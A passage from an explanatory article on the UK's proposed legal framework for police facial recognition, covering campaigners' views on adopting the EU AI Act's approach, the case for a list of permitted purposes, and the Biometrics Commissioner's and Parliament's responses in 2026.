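Campaigners disagree about whether to copy the EU's AI Act. Liberty, a British civil liberties organisation, told the consultation that it wanted legislation with a short list of permitted purposes, inspired by the Act, and independent approval. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* warned that the Act's safeguards are vague and that authorities can get around many of them. The possibility of identifying unmasked people overnight lends some support to that warning. But for health fines, even an imperfect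 list has an advantage over a general proportionality test, because a government that wanted to use the cameras in the next epidemic would have to ask Parliament to change the list. Under a general test, it could start using them and defend the decision in court later.

By mid-November 2026, the government had not yet put its Police Reform Bill before Parliament. William Webster, who oversees police use of biometrics and public cameras as the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). But he asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, and who would decide whether each use of the technology was acceptable. On 25 November, Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology, including live face recognition.
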